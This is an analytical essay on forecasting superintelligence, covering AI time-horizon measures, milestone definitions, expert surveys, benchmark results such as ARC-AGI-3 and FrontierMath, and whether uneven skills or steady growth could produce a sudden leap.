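Ord has since dropped the assumption that an AI's failure rate is constant during a task. The researcher Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the rate to rise or fall, and found that it fell for every AI system. Ord accepted this result in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. With the typical curve shape Hamilton found, the 80 percent horizon is 0.15 times the 50 percent horizon, and the 99 percent horizon is about 1/1,160 of it. For Opus 4.5, that gives an 80 percent horizon of 44 minutes, which is closer to the measured 27 minutes but still too high. Ord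 said the discrepancy puzzled him.

METR's own logistic curve gives yet another conversion. METR (2026) states it as

horizon at success rate p = 50% horizon × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

where β is how steeply success falls with task length. If the curve passes through both of METR's values for Opus 4.5, β is 0.58 and the 99 percent horizon is about seven seconds. The constant-hazard model puts it at four minutes. Ord reports that Hamilton's curve makes the 99 percent horizon a twentieth of what the logistic curve does, and that the data don't favour either. He calls horizons at this level "deeply uncertain". A forecaster can't simply demand 99 percent reliability and convert the 50 percent trend, because the choice of conversion alone moves the date by years.

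There is also a dispute about what these curves show. Suppose an AI system has a constant hazard on every task, but its half-life is one hour on half of the tasks and 16 hours on the rest. Across all tasks, its 50 percent horizon is about three hours and its 80 percent horizon 40 minutes, a ratio of 0.22. The curve looks as if the hazard falls during a task, but only because the longer tasks that the system completes are more often ones it finds easy. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves a general version of this point and concludes that a horizon curve can't establish that hazards decline within tasks. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. Zhao found no evidence of a declining hazard for any model in such runs from METR's data, though the analysis depends on assumptions that can't be checked against the data.

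The repeated runs also help clarify what an 80 percent success rate means. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that in 83 percent of cases an AI system either succeeded in every attempt at a task or failed in every one, against about 60 percent if the attempts had been independent. A system with an 80 percent success rate is thus closer to one that always succeeds at four tasks in five than to one that fails a fifth of its attempts at every task, so letting it try again would help less than the percentage suggests.

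This variation between tasks of the same length may also mean that METR's 80 percent horizons are too high. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, modeled this variation and concluded that the published horizons are about ten times too high. Correcting for that would add 3.3 doublings to any forecast that starts from them.

### Milestones defined by whom AI could replace

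Some forecasters instead define milestones by comparing AI with the people who do a job. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast by a small research group called the AI Futures Project, includes five such milestones.

- An Automated Coder (AC) can replace the whole programming staff of a leading AI company. With 5 percent of the company's computing power, it would get as much coding done as the human programmers would without AI.
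- A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) makes the company's human researchers obsolete too. Its research taste, meaning its skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, matches that of the best researcher. In the later wording of Lifland and colleagues, a company would rather fire all its researchers and rely on AI than employ the best researchers in the world without AI.
- A Superintelligent AI Researcher is ahead of the company's best researcher by twice the gap between that person and the median researcher.
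- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) equals or beats the leading human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work. As a test, the project asks whether it could fully automate 95 percent of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare.
- An artificial superintelligence is ahead of the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

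Only the last of these is superintelligence in the sense of far exceeding the best humans in every field. A SAR might be mediocre at law or medicine, and a TED-AI might only equal the best human experts. But Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, calls a system superintelligent if it can fully automate AI research, so his date for superintelligence is a date for what the AI Futures Project would call a SAR.

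Nobody could directly check the "twice the gap" definitions, even though they look precise. For researchers, the AI Futures Project measures the gap in standard deviations. If the best researcher is three standard deviations above the median, a Superintelligent AI Researcher has to be nine above it. In a normal distribution, about one person in nine billion billion is that far above the median, and only about a hundred billion people have ever lived. The project deals with this by imagining researchers drawn from any number of parallel Earths.

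Milestones of this kind describe what the forecaster cares about, but they aren't points on a growth curve. The AI Futures Project still has to guess what time horizon an Automated Coder would have in order to forecast when one will arrive. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, asked in December 2025 whether an 80 percent horizon of one month would be enough or whether the horizon would have to be 100 years. The two answers are about ten doublings apart, which is almost three and a half years if each doubling takes four months.

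His best guess was three years, but he cut it to one year in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings the milestone forward by about six months. His median date for the Automated Coder moved by more, from late 2029 to mid-2028, because he also shortened his estimated doubling time from five and a half months to four.

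Revising the threshold this way is reasonable. If a system with a 12-hour horizon is more useful than expected, full automation of coding probably requires a shorter horizon than expected. But Opus 4.6 was also one of the models whose long horizons led him to shorten his estimate of the doubling time, so it affected his date twice, through the doubling time (T) and the threshold (Q*). If METR overestimated the model's horizon, the error would have affected his estimate of the doubling time. His change to the threshold rested on an impression of the model's usefulness, which nobody can measure.

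### How far definitions move the date

Surveys and prediction sites ask people for a date directly, which avoids choosing a task length but still requires a definition. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of all human occupations. Sarma and colleagues suggest that the second question also requires the economy to deploy the technology, but according to the AI Futures Project, it asked when occupations could be automated. An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines outperform people at every task, it is hard to see why some occupations could not be automated for another 69 years. Part of the difference must come from how the survey asked the question.

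In late July 2026, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected a "weakly general" AI system in August 2028 and the first "general" one in October 2032. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it would double about twelve times between those dates. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* argues that Metaculus's definition of AGI is both too strict and too lax. It requires skill in robotics, where progress has lagged, so a system that could do remote office work might not meet it. But it doesn't require the ability to carry out long projects or have new scientific ideas, so a system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

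The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which covers a survey from spring 2026, uses a stricter definition. A commercially available system counts as AGI if, in each mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks and costs no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065.

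Half of 80 percent is 40 percent, so these experts' answers imply roughly a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050 and an even chance only in the late 2050s. The word "every" also makes the date later, because a system that lags in even one occupation doesn't qualify. An AI that surpassed all human physicists, lawyers and programmers would not count if it remained a weak translator, or if it cost six times as much as the people it replaced.

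Definitions don't explain all of the disagreement, however. TED-AI sets a higher bar for skill, the level of top experts rather than the Forecasting Research Institute's 90th percentile, but it covers only 95 percent of remote jobs and has a looser limit on cost. Yet Lifland and colleagues gave TED-AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028, more than two decades before the panel's median. Sarma and colleagues likewise found that people with similar training and the same data forecast very different dates even when the definition is fixed.

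### Could any task length mean superintelligence?

A long time horizon doesn't imply superhuman quality. Suppose an AI system completes half of all year-long software projects, each to the standard of a competent engineer. Its horizon is one work-year, and it would transform the software industry, but it is no better at the work than the engineers whose times set the scale. METR's measure wouldn't distinguish it from a system that completed the same projects brilliantly, because a program marks most answers only as passes or failures. Superhuman quality is also possible on short tasks. A chess program chooses moves that no grandmaster could find, though choosing a move takes a person only a few minutes.

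A defender of the time horizon could set the threshold at tasks too long for any single person, and argue that a system that finishes them is superhuman. A 40-year career contains about 80,000 working hours, which is 12.3 doublings from 16 hours. At four months per doubling, AI would reach that horizon in the spring of 2030. Moss considered a horizon of 125 years. His 95 percent range for reaching it was mid-2031 to late 2033 if growth is exponential, and mid-2028 to early 2032 on one superexponential curve.

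A task can take a long time because it is difficult or because it is large. Translating an enormous program from one programming language to another might take one engineer decades, even though a good engineer could do every step. A hundred ordinary people do a century's worth of work every year. Redwood Research found that AI can often complete massive software tasks when the results are easy to check, which suggests that AI already handles large tasks better than difficult ones. A horizon of 125 years on large tasks would show remarkable persistence, but it wouldn't show that the system can solve a problem that no expert has been able to solve.

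Another option is to define the horizon as the task length at which AI and people have equal success rates. Kokotajlo considers this the natural reading, on which a person is the better choice for jobs much longer than the horizon and the AI is the better choice for much shorter ones. A system that beats people at every task length would then have an infinite horizon, so no finite threshold marks the point where AI overtakes them.

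The comparison also depends heavily on which people are chosen. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* applied it to Claude Opus 4.5. Measured against METR's human testers, the system had a horizon of 444 billion minutes, or 3.7 million work-years. The horizon fell to 35.9 minutes under the assumption that properly motivated engineers would succeed about twice as often on the longest tasks. The horizon is the point where the AI and human success curves cross, and when the curves are nearly parallel, a modest shift in one moves that point a long way. The estimated date at which AI would match people moved much less, from early to late 2026, because it depended on the gap between the success rates, which had changed far less than the horizon.

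Even an infinite horizon of this kind would show only that AI does better than the people in the comparison, possibly by a small margin. Superintelligence requires a large margin over the best humans, which minutes of human work don't measure. The AI Futures Project's forecast reflects this limit by using the time horizon only to estimate when coding will be fully automated. After that, the horizon keeps growing in the model but no longer directly affects the results, which depend on how quickly AI improves at choosing and interpreting experiments. The project describes its final step, from skill at AI research to general ability, as "very rough".

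## From specialised skill to general ability

Like others, the AI Futures Project finds it hard to model the step from one skill to general ability. Programs have overtaken the best humans in one field after another, but forecasters could not tell from any of those victories how far away general intelligence was.

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, four games to one. In 2020 the company's AlphaFold 2 predicted the three-dimensional structure of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods measure it.

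Chess programs kept improving after 1997. By 2021, the best one's Elo rating was so far above that of the highest-rated human on record that it should score about 46 points for every point the human scored. It could still only play chess. A forecaster who had measured AI capability by chess ratings, and set the threshold for superintelligence at the world champion's level, would have dated its arrival to 1997.

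Chess suits machines unusually well because its rules are fully known, a program can play millions of games against itself, and every game ends with a clear result. In 2017 DeepMind showed that a single general learning method, AlphaZero, could master chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but each game needed a separate network, which could play only that game.

These systems did contribute to general AI. AlphaGo learned partly by reinforcement learning, which AI companies now use to teach language models to reason. But nobody in 2016 could have said how large that contribution would be, because it depended on language models that did not yet exist.

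### Two definitions of general intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that answers an agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a maze, a game or a stock market. Their formula is

intelligence = Σ 2^(−K) × V, summed over all computable environments

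where V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, on a scale that stops at 1, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. Simple environments therefore count for more. One that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

On this definition, mastering chess adds almost nothing to an agent's score. Even if 200 bits were enough to specify the game, which is optimistic, perfect play would add at most 2^(−200). An agent earns a high score by doing fairly well in a huge variety of settings, most of which its designers never thought about. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, though, because no procedure can find the shortest program for every environment. The weights also depend on the programming language used to count the bits. Since the total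 can't exceed 1, intelligence in this sense couldn't grow exponentially for long.

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill is the wrong thing to measure, because developers can produce it at almost any fixed task by building in knowledge or supplying enough practice. One of his examples is OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 at a professional level after the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice. Within days of its public release, players well below the top rank had found strategies that beat it reliably.

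Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. A simplified version of his formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of [skill reached × difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)]

Prior knowledge is what a system knows before it starts a task, and experience is what it learns from while practising. The difficulty of generalising depends on how much the test situations differ from the practice. If two systems with the same small amount of prior knowledge reach the same standard at a new game, one after 10 hours of practice and the other after 10,000, they score the same on a test of skill, but on Chollet's measure the first is about a thousand times as intelligent at that task.

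Language models look much less impressive by this standard than by their exam results. Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on small amounts of text, estimate that a child encounters fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, since evolution has given the child a good deal of prior knowledge, which Chollet's formula counts against the child.

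A forecaster who follows Legg and Hutter would test AI systems on as many unrelated tasks as possible, including some that their makers couldn't prepare for. One who follows Chollet would record how much data, practice and built-in knowledge each new skill takes. The ECI is closer to the first approach because it combines many tests, but people choose those tests because other people find them interesting, and the index doesn't account for how much training went into a score. Nobody has a long enough record of either breadth of ability or efficiency of learning to calculate a doubling time.

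An employer may not care how much practice a system needed if it does the job. If AI companies can afford to train their systems on every task people pay for, inefficient learning might be enough to automate most office work. It is less likely to produce superintelligence, because a system that goes far beyond the best experts has no expert examples left to copy and, outside games and formal proofs, often has no easy way to practise.

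### Skills that rise together

A specialised measure could still indicate general ability if models skilled in one field were reliably skilled in others, and language models mostly have been. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) compared about a hundred models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. A single factor accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variation in scores, so a model's position on that one scale could be used to estimate its result on each test fairly well. The ECI's single number per model also fits most benchmark scores well, though part of the variation it explains comes from some benchmarks being harder than others.

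Abilities can share a common factor even if improving one does nothing for the others. Among schoolchildren aged 5 to 15, height and vocabulary rise together because both increase with age, but growing taller doesn't teach a child words. Similarly, newer AI models tend to be better at everything because their makers have spent more on computing and data of every kind. The correlation between skills supports a forecast as long as companies keep improving all of them at once, but it can weaken if companies concentrate on the skills that are cheapest to train.

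There are already signs of such differences. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Epoch AI looked for a second pattern in benchmark scores after accounting for general ability. For their overall ability, some models, especially Anthropic's Claude, did better on agentic tasks, where an AI system acts over many steps, and worse in mathematics and vision.

In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR compared nine benchmarks in fields including mathematics contests, science questions, programming, computer use, video understanding and driving. It estimated how long people needed for the tasks in each. Horizons were growing in every field, with a median doubling time of about four months, but their lengths differed by a factor of more than 100. The 50 percent horizon was an hour or more on many reasoning and coding benchmarks, but about two minutes for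 operating a computer through its screen. METR thought poor tools might explain part of that gap.

A hundredfold gap is 6.6 doublings. A lagging field that doubles every four months would take about 27 months to reach the leading fields' current level. But METR's doubling times ranged from 2.5 to 17 months, and at 17 months per doubling the same gap takes more than nine years to close. A forecast of general ability therefore depends more on how fast the slowest field improves than on the fact that every field is improving.

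### Mathematics ahead, and new puzzles behind

Mathematics has advanced fastest. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems that can take specialists weeks. When it launched in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5 percent of them. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 percent, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores come from different sets of problems, because Epoch AI corrected the test in June 2026 after finding errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. Such errors can lower a score, but they can't explain a rise from 5 percent to almost 98 percent.

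AI has also produced new mathematics. Williams (2026) reports in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Williams adds that others have independently verified the proof. Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, told a summit organised by NDTV that AI systems are in many ways already superintelligent in mathematics. He also called their abilities "spiky" and said they can still fall short in common sense.

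AI ability can be uneven even within a single subject. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* tested a public variant of the Google model that had reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The variant got a grade-school word problem wrong, with a mistake that resembled a human cognitive bias, and cited mathematical papers that didn't exist or didn't contain the results it attributed to them. Models have improved a great deal since then, so this is stronger evidence about AI in 2025 than about AI now.

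Chollet designed the original ARC-AGI test to measure what he thought exams missed. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so practice on old puzzles should help less than practice for ordinary exams. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released the harder ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, after checking that at least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts.

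ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026. It consists of small games without instructions, in which the player must work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. An AI system's score depends on how many actions it uses compared with people. The ARC-AGI-3 figures below come from the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3*, *Claude Opus 5* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (all 2026).

| Test | Date | AI system | Score | Conditions |
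|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | Best at launch | About 5% | Original 50 problems |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | Corrected set of 43 problems |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Best at launch | Below 10% | Unseen puzzles |
| ARC-AGI-2 | February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% | Google's announcement, with a score that ARC Prize verified |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Semi-private games |
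| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Semi-private games |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | ARC Prize's Standard harness |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter harness |

A model's score on one test can be a poor guide to its score on the next. In early 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98 percent on the original ARC-AGI, 77 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and 0.37 percent on ARC-AGI-3. The same organisation designed all three to measure how well a system copes with novelty, and people can solve all three. Being good at inferring rules from finished examples evidently didn't give the model much skill at exploring a game to find its rules.

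The two Astra scores on ARC-AGI-3 come from the same day but from different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes observations to a model, stores its notes and carries out its moves. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies, while the Provider Adapter harness includes features that OpenAI designed to manage the model's working memory. Astra scored 37 points higher with the Provider Adapter harness. Whether it had almost mastered the test or was well short of doing so depends on whether those features count as part of the AI system. A customer would probably count them, but someone comparing models across companies has good reason not to.

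OpenAI said that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, but ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. That caution is reasonable, because the test is meant to use novel tasks, and they become less novel once every company knows the format. Chollet has suggested that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. By that standard, the saturation of a test matters less than how long its designers take to devise the next one.

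People who expect rapid progress can point to how quickly AI closes the gaps in its abilities. The best like-for-like score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5 to 62.7 percent in a little over five months, doubling about every three weeks. This shows that a skill that looks almost absent in spring can be strong by autumn, though not that general ability doubled every three weeks in 2026. A list of current weaknesses is therefore a poor guide to what AI will be unable to do a year later.

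### Success rates on real research work

Benchmarks also differ from people's daily work. OpenAI tried to measure that work in *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026. An AI agent went through records of what OpenAI's researchers had asked coding agents to do, judged whether each task had succeeded and estimated how long a person would have needed. OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but a person had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

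In the same post, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. The two statements are compatible because the definition of an intern allows for human direction. The claim is therefore about a supervised assistant rather than a system with a time horizon of several days.

A second post under the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), followed in November. It estimates that between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23 to 46 percent for work of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for work of four to eight hours. Success rates varied widely by type of work: 79 percent for monitoring training runs, 35 percent for launching them and 25 percent for writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's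 *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) also lists 69 percent for communication, 58 percent for analysis and 43 percent for building research infrastructure. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) adds 72 percent for technical questions and 29 percent for building environments in which to train and test models.

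With differences this large, the overall rate can change even if the agents' abilities don't. If researchers split their requests equally between monitoring runs and writing code for running models, the average success rate would be 52 percent. If monitoring made up 70 percent of requests, it would be 63 percent. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate. The success rate could also understate the agents' improvement if researchers who have come to trust them hand over harder work.

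Google has released similar figures for its Gemini 4 Argon model. Naam estimates from the two companies' charts that the 80 percent horizon on internal tasks is about nine minutes for Google and, after his adjustment, 16 minutes for OpenAI. The benchmark-based estimates are roughly six and nine hours, which are 41 and 33 times longer. He also calculates that the original AI 2027 scenario, the AI Futures Project's story of a rapid takeoff, overestimated the length of real tasks AI could complete by a factor of more than 100.

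OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. Suppose the typical task in the shorter group takes 2.8 hours and the typical task in the longer group 5.7 hours, the geometric middles of the two ranges. A logistic curve of METR's kind through each month's pair of success rates gives these horizons:

| Month | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
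| October 2026 | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |

The October value matches Naam's partly by luck, since two points don't determine a curve well and 16 minutes is far below the shortest task in either group. The 50 percent horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's benchmark, while the 80 percent horizon grew by about 30 percent in seven months. Naam is right that the 80 percent horizon lags far behind the forecasts, but on these figures his conclusion depends heavily on requiring 80 percent success.

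Tasks that fail for reasons unrelated to their length have a large effect on the 80 percent horizon. An agent with a constant hazard and a 50 percent horizon of four hours has an 80 percent horizon of 77 minutes. If 15 percent of requests are bound to fail because the researcher left something out or a tool was broken, the agent has to succeed at 94 percent of the rest to reach 80 percent overall, and its 80 percent horizon drops to 21 minutes. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure for such failures, including errors in the agents' tools. He says the uncertainty in the adjustment doesn't much change his conclusions.

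There are other reasons to be careful with the ratios of 33 and 41.

- The human times differ. If specialists really are ten times as fast as the people METR times, the gaps shrink to about 3 and 4, or roughly two doublings.
- The judges differ. A program marks most of METR's tasks as passed or failed, whereas an AI classifier at OpenAI had to infer success from records of a conversation.
- The benchmark side of the comparison is itself an extrapolation from index scores.
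- Even on METR's tasks, the 80 percent horizon may not describe typical work. *My picture of the present in AI* argues that it depends increasingly on fairly niche tasks that are not central to software engineering or AI research, and on which tasks the testers happen to include.

None of these objections eliminates the gap, and some of them support Naam's broader point. Ambiguous requests and broken tools are part of real work, and a human colleague would often ask what was meant or repair the tool. Anyone forecasting when AI can do a job, rather than when it can pass a test, therefore has to justify using the adjusted figure.

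Google's documents contain the same contrast. The Indian Express's *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google’s new AI model* reports that Argon set a record of 77.9 percent on DeepSWE, a benchmark meant to reflect long, realistic software projects. iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) reports that Argon solved only about half of the tasks in one of DeepMind's internal tests. Some Google employees doubted that the model was as good as its published scores suggested, particularly at programming, according to iDNES.cz's *Gemini 4 míří k uživatelům. Uvnitř Googlu ale budí pochybnosti a rozpaky*. The two tests contain different tasks, so the lower score alone doesn't prove that the higher one is inflated.

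### When one skill stands still

How much a lagging skill matters depends on how a job combines the skills it needs. In this example, a job requires five equally important skills, and an AI system starts at level 1 in each. Its level in four of them doubles every four months, while the fifth never improves. The table shows the system's overall performance under four assumptions about how the skills combine.

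| How the skills combine | After 1 doubling | After 3 | After 10 | Time for the whole to improve tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They add up (arithmetic mean) | 1.8 | 6.6 | 819 | 14 months |
| They multiply (geometric mean) | 1.7 | 5.3 | 256 | 17 months |
| They take turns (total speed) | 1.7 | 3.3 | 5.0 | Never |
| The weakest sets the limit (minimum) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Never |

Skills add up when they serve separate purposes, as in a business that sells translation to some customers and bookkeeping to others. They multiply when each makes the others more valuable. In that case the whole still grows exponentially, but it takes five months to double instead of four. The third row describes a project with five stages of equal length, where the numbers stand for speed. Even if four stages take no time, the last takes a fifth of the original time, so the project can go at most five times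 as fast. The fourth row is like a production line whose slowest machine determines the output.

After one doubling, the first three rows are almost the same. Early data from a company that has begun to use AI would therefore be little help in predicting whether AI will soon do a job hundreds of times better or speed it up fivefold at most.

The same arithmetic applies to reliability. If four parts of a job each succeed 90 percent of the time and the fifth succeeds half the time, the whole job succeeds 33 percent of the time. Improving the first four parts to 99.9 percent raises the job's success rate only to just under 50 percent. DeepMind's figures fit this pattern. AI writes more than 75 percent of its production code, iXBT reports, but in September agents handled only 11.9 percent of proposed code changes from start to finish, up from 7.5 percent in April, and people still had to edit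 the rest.

The fourth row matters most for superintelligence, because superintelligence is defined as superiority at virtually all cognitive tasks. If a system passes the best humans in law in 2028, in physics in 2029 and in running organisations in 2036, it becomes superintelligent in 2036 at the earliest, however far ahead it is in physics by then. "Virtually" allows an exception or two, but not in a skill that many other tasks need, such as judging whether a plan is good.

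People work around weak links. A firm can let AI do four parts of a job and keep a person for the fifth, and may profit greatly. AI can also sometimes use a strength to make up for a weakness. A system with poor judgment about which approach to try can try a hundred, if it can check the results easily. Weak skills can also improve, as the scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. The weakest-link argument therefore explains well why impressive test scores haven't yet led to complete automation, but it can't show that the lagging skills will keep lagging.

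### Could AI research supply the other skills?

Many people who expect superintelligence soon think that AI only has to become good at one specialised job, AI research, and that the systems this research produces can then acquire other abilities. In the version Williams describes, this recursive self-improvement starts within a few years and quickly leads to superintelligence.

If this is right, most of the unevenness in AI ability across fields doesn't affect when superintelligence will arrive. An AI researcher that knows little law could still build a system that excels at it. Human researchers have done similar things many times. None of AlphaGo's programmers could have beaten Lee Sedol, and nobody on the AlphaFold team could tell a protein's shape by looking at its sequence. They needed to be good at building learning systems, which then acquired these skills from data or practice.

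However, both teams had data to train on. AlphaGo could keep generating games by playing against itself, and AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had determined over several decades. Many other skills have no such supply of data. Turner told NDTV that AI systems would improve at strategic thinking if people gave them tasks like running a company. That seems plausible, but a company's results arrive over months and years, and it is hard to tell which decisions caused them. A very able AI researcher couldn't simply write the missing data, but it might find ways to learn from less feedback, which would be an advance in Chollet's sense.

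AI research also combines several skills. OpenAI's September post uses Epoch AI's scheme to divide it into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents produced. The success rates of 79 and 25 percent both come from within AI research, so the weakest-link argument applies there before it applies to anything else. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) similarly concludes that AI is automating some components of AI research but not significantly accelerating it from end to end.

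AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* examined the parts of research that are hardest to check. Its team asked researchers who had written two unpublished papers for their main research questions, then gave AI agents those questions, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers rejected both resulting papers. The agents proposed directions that the reviewers found impressive, but soon dropped them based on poor or artificial data. When their own automated reviews pointed out problems, the agents added caveats instead of changing course, and both stopped with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

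Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Still, a success rate on short tasks would hardly reveal failures like these. Abandoning a good idea on the first day takes only a few minutes, and the paper could still fail even if everything the agents did afterwards was competent.

AI's research judgment may be improving too. Infobae reports that OpenAI's pre-training specialists, who work on the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited Codex with key insights. Specialists in later stages of training and in safety monitoring still attributed all the ideas they named to people. One researcher had no confidence that humans would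 keep their advantage for long.

Even complete automation of AI research might not be enough to make AI progress self-sustaining. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) accepts that narrow superintelligence already exists but estimates that the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Williams, who is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics, reports that they expect superintelligence to be more uneven and less powerful than its proponents do, but he thinks none of the sceptical arguments he knows of is decisive.

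A forecast of when superintelligence will arrive through automated AI research must estimate both how long AI will take to master AI research as a whole and how long the systems it builds will then need to learn everything else. Forecasters have concentrated on the first period. The time needed to learn a skill has varied by field. AlphaZero needed only days of self-play to learn Go, while DeepMind's researchers worked on protein structure prediction from 2016 to 2020, even with a large public database already available.

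## Whether steady growth can produce a sudden leap

An exponential curve has no sudden leaps. If a quantity doubles every four months, anyone who knows its current value can work out the next one. So the argument that superintelligence will take the world by surprise because AI is improving exponentially needs a further premise. Writers have offered several: most people may extrapolate in straight lines, steady gains may carry AI over a threshold, the range of human ability may be narrow, a new method may break the trend, or the strongest systems may be out of public view. AI that speeds up AI research could also make progress sudden, but growth would then no longer be steady.

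"Sudden" can mean that a large change happens quickly, or that it comes without warning. A solar eclipse darkens the sky within minutes, but astronomers predict it years ahead. Dry rot can spread through a house for years before anyone notices.

### Straight-line expectations

Suppose a capability measure stood at 4 last year, stands at 8 today and doubles every year. Someone who expects it to keep gaining 4 points a year will forecast that it reaches 64 in 14 years, but it will take three. Revising the forecast each year to use the latest gain corrects the error only gradually. After one year the gain is 8 points and the forecast moves from year 14 to year 7. After two years the gain is 16 points and the forecast moves to year 4, but the measure reaches 64 in year 3.

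The surprise here comes entirely from the forecast, and a chart with a logarithmic axis would remove it. So although this premise explains why many people would ignore a warning, it doesn't show that warning is impossible, and it has no bearing on when superintelligence will arrive.

The choice of curve can greatly change the size of a leap. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes the steamship Great Eastern, which in 1858 weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Measured against linear or exponential growth in the size of British warships, it was about 400 years early. But the warships' growth was closer to a hyperbola, and on that curve the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years early. The hyperbola would have reached infinitely large ships by the late 1860s, but by many measures no one built a ship larger than the Great Eastern for about forty years.

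### Smooth gains that cross a threshold

Long tasks magnify small gains in reliability. If a task has 50 steps and any error ruins it, an AI system that gets each step right 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, completes the task about 0.5 percent of the time (0.9⁵⁰). At 99 percent per step, it succeeds about 61 percent of the time.

The table shows what happens if the error rate halves every year.

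| Year | Chance of an error at each step | Success on a 10-step task | On a 50-step task | On a 200-step task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 11% | 0.001% | Practically 0 |
| 2 | 10% | 35% | 0.5% | Practically 0 |
| 3 | 5% | 60% | 7.7% | 0.003% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 78% | 28% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 1.25% | 88% | 53% | 8% |
| 6 | 0.6% | 94% | 73% | 29% |

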